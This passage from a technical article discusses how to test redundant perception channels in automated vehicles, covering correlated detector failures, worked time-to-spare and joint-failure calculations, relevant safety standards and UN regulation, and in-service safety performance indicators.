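Testers record the share of runs with a collision and the speed of each impact, because a level of mitigation may make a crash less severe without preventing it.

**Availability.** Testers count the runs in which the car completes the journey by itself, in a reasonable time and without a collision.

A channel switch, a hard stop or a corrected command is a false intervention if the car would have stayed safe without it. Nobody can know this for certain on the road, but in the simulator, the matching run with the level of mitigation that intervened switched off shows what would have happened. Testers also need to set a minimum distance so that a near miss in that run doesn't count as safe.

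**Time to spare.** A detector can recognize an error and still be too late. The useful figure is

time to spare = time left to react − detection time − response delay.

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s toward a pedestrian 40 meters ahead and can brake at 7.5 m/s². It needs 15 meters to stop, so it has 25 meters, or 1.67 seconds, before it must brake. If the system detects the error after 0.5 seconds and needs another 0.4 seconds to switch channels and apply the brakes, it has 0.77 seconds to spare. If detection takes 1.4 seconds, the car brakes 0.13 seconds too late and hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. A table of detection rates would count both cases as successes. An average would also hide the late detections, so testers should report the worst few percent of cases.

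Manufacturers should set the pass criteria before the first test run. In *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025) show such a process for a truck that reverses a semi-trailer into a loading dock. They derive measurable indicators from the users' needs and safety goals, select scenarios, and allocate the tests to a simulator, a scale model and a real truck. Coverage targets and a stopping rule determine when the tests are complete. The example does not include redundant channels, but setting the criteria in advance would also keep a manufacturer of a redundant system from choosing the most favourable measure after seeing the results. Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to judge whether a set of tests covers enough of the possible situations.

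### One shared case in ten

The run with the same error in two channels deserves the most attention, because weaknesses that channels share can account for most of the remaining risk even when they are rare.

Suppose each of two channels is insufficient 1% of the time. If their insufficiencies are independent, both are insufficient at once for

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the time.

Suppose that a tenth of each channel's bad moments come from conditions that defeat both, such as very heavy snow. These shared moments make up 0.1% of the time. Each channel's other bad moments make up 0.9% of the time, and they coincide by chance for 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008% of the time. In total, both channels are bad at once about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as if they were independent.

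This affects how much a better channel is worth.

| Improvement | Each channel insufficient | Both insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.108% |
| Halve the insufficiencies that are not shared | 0.55% | 0.102% |
| Halve the shared insufficiencies | 0.95% | 0.058% |

The first improvement nearly halves each channel's insufficient time but lowers the joint figure by only 6%. The second removes almost half of the joint cases, although its effect is barely noticeable in tests of a single channel. Intra-channel mitigation can therefore look excellent when one channel is tested alone but add little to the combined system if it removes errors that the other channel would have exposed anyway.

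Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula for two subsystems with the same small failure probability p:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the result is again 0.11%.

In the most favorable case analyzed, direct statistical proof that a perception system is safer than human drivers would take 1.5 trillion labeled images. Two independent subsystems, tested separately, would need only about 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them raises that to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough would itself take about as many images as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy does not make safety easy to prove, even though it can make a car safer.

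### How far perception models err together

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between failures in pairs of small image-recognition networks. It was about 0.7 when both networks were trained on the same images. With separate training images, it fell to 0.58 for handwritten letters and about 0.65 for small photographs. Using different architectures barely changed it. At a correlation of 0.6, two channels that each fail 1% of the time would fail together 0.61% of the time, 61 times as often as if their failures were independent.

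The correlation was close to 1 for the images the networks were most certain about, and about 0.25 for those they were least certain about. Uncertainty estimates may therefore give little warning of the errors that two networks share. Training the networks to make different mistakes could remove the average correlation, but each network then performed worse. Showing the networks a three-dimensional object from different sides was more effective, but still did not make their errors independent. These were toy tasks, and the different views only imitated different sensors, so the figures do not apply directly to a camera and a radar.

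More relevant evidence comes from Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They tested seven object detectors on 2,000 camera images from the CARLA driving simulator and compared all 21 possible pairs. Their measure of error coverage is

coverage = 1 − average share of objects that every detector gets wrong,

where the errors include missed objects and ghost objects. Depending on the pair, both detectors were wrong about 7% to 16% of the objects.

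The published results also allow a rough check of whether the detectors' errors are independent. At least one of the detectors FCOS and SSD was wrong in 32.2% of cases, and both were wrong in 7.1%. These two figures add up to the sum of the detectors' individual error rates, so the average error rate is 19.65%. If the errors were independent, both detectors would be wrong in at most 0.1965², or 3.9%, of cases.

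| Pair | Both wrong | Expected if independent, at most |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 15.8% | 5.2% |

The best pair of detectors shared nearly twice as many errors as expected if their errors were independent, and the two closely related YOLO detectors shared four times as many as expected. If the detectors in each pair were equally accurate, the correlations between their errors would be about 0.2 and 0.7, respectively.

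Adding detectors had diminishing returns. A single detector was wrong in 19.4% of cases. Two detectors were both wrong in 9.6% of cases, three were all wrong in 6.8%, and five in 4.4%, whereas five independent detectors of similar quality would all be wrong in only about 0.03%. Using different detectors also reduced shared errors more than using different viewpoints. When five cameras mounted side by side used the same detector, it was wrong on all five in 9.7% of cases, about the same as for two different detectors with a single camera.

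These figures are the best that any voting rule could achieve, because no vote can recover an object that every detector gets wrong. Real votes did much worse. A majority vote among five detectors reached a mean average precision of 55.9%, below the 58.8% of the best single detector. The arbiter's ability to recognize the correct channel therefore needs its own test.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted artificial objects into street images and found that detectors missed them in particular areas, largely regardless of what the object was. These areas differed between models, so a second model can detect some of the objects the first one misses.

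Conventional software has the same problem when several programs follow one specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of human programmers. The agents wrote programs that use radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and 48 of the programs passed the entrance test. In a million test cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

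Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios had no failures. Two driving channels with separately written planners could likewise share a mistake if both teams worked from the same unclear requirement.

### Measuring the diversity of channels

In 2023, Hanselaar and colleagues knew of no way to measure how different two channels are. Nagao and Machida's coverage figure now provides one for object detectors by showing how many errors a particular combination shares. Developers can use it to help choose detectors before deciding how to combine them.

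The problem remains largely unsolved for complete channels. The coverage figure does not include prediction or planning, and two channels with different detectors may use the same map. Calculating the figure requires labeled images, so it covers only errors in situations that somebody has recorded. Hanselaar and colleagues were also concerned about unknown insufficiencies.

Testers could extend the idea by running both channels through the same scenarios and counting the moments when neither has an acceptable trajectory. This count would include planning errors and ignore harmless differences between world models. Testers could use it to rank pairs of channels, but if they tried to prove a very low rate of joint failure, they would face the data problem that Gottschalk and colleagues describe.

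### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 26262 lists fault injection among its methods for testing safety mechanisms. According to Werling and colleagues, however, the standard is based on the assumption that the specification is already safe and that developers will correct every error they find. This does not suit perception, because intensive testing will always reveal violations of a requirement such as detecting every pedestrian within 50 meters to an accuracy of 1 meter.

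ISO 21448 covers these errors. According to Patel and colleagues, it calls for tests of the software, the hardware and the complete vehicle under varied conditions. For cars that drive without supervision, it also suggests dividing an acceptable overall risk into performance targets for the components. Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning but, they write, assumes that somebody has already set those targets. They conclude that existing standards alone cannot validate a car at Level 3 or above. Their paper makes this case in order to present BMW's own framework, which includes a separate analysis of dependent performance.

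Two further documents cover the whole car. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. UL 4600 centers on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Results from the four-way test could support a claim in such a case, for example that cross-channel analysis still prevents collisions when a channel's own protection has failed.

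The new UN regulation also relies on this kind of argument. According to a session report quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must show that their simulations and track tests are credible. The regulation is not yet in force. According to the United Nations, the text will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations object by the end of January 2027.

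*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by the testing-software vendor Foretellix, explains that manufacturers must consider three types of situation. Nominal situations are normal driving, critical situations require prompt action to avoid or mitigate a crash, and failure situations are those in which a system fault prevents the car from driving properly. Some of the chosen scenarios must require the car to start a fallback response. By these definitions, a detector that has no fault but misses a pedestrian does not create a failure situation. A manufacturer that injected errors only into its "failure" scenarios would therefore leave out functional insufficiencies.

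According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a proposed amendment to a parallel UN text, the global technical regulation, would require manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, including any fallback, redundancy and diversity of systems. They would also have to document the limits of their simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs also summarizes further amendments that the European Commission proposed in October 2026, including an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would address events like the one in Wuhan, which tests on individual cars can easily miss.

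### Safety performance indicators in service

Tests before release depend on assumptions about traffic, weather and the channels' errors. A safety performance indicator measures whether such an assumption still holds on the road. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes the recommendation to attach indicators to individual claims in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 makes these indicators mandatory.

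For example, a manufacturer might assume in its safety case that two channels both detect an object dangerously late at most once per 100,000 kilometers. It would then expect at most 10 such events in a million kilometers. If the fleet records 18, engineers should investigate even if no collision has occurred, because at the assumed maximum rate, a count that high would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

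Late detections are a useful indicator because the car can record them without outside help. When an object first appears in both world models at 15 meters on an open road, both channels have probably missed it until then. The car cannot record an object this way if neither channel ever detects it.

Counting how often the channels disagree is a poor way to detect weaknesses they share. In the earlier example, exactly one channel is insufficient 1.98% of the time if the errors are independent, and 1.78% of the time if a tenth are shared. A manufacturer could mistake this slight fall in disagreements for an improvement, even though joint errors, which this count misses, increase elevenfold.

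Indicators can also raise false alarms and miss hazards, as Selva Kumar found with a set covering localization, object detection, planning and the behavior of the whole car. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the indicators perform as expected. For instance, a manufacturer could count the collisions and emergency stops that occurred without a prior warning from any indicator.

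Selva Kumar's design also feeds the results back into development. The cars send data to a cloud service, which looks for hazardous scenarios and can export them as files for a simulator. Engineers could then run each scenario, including those in which both channels were wrong, through the same four configurations and repeat the runs after every software update.
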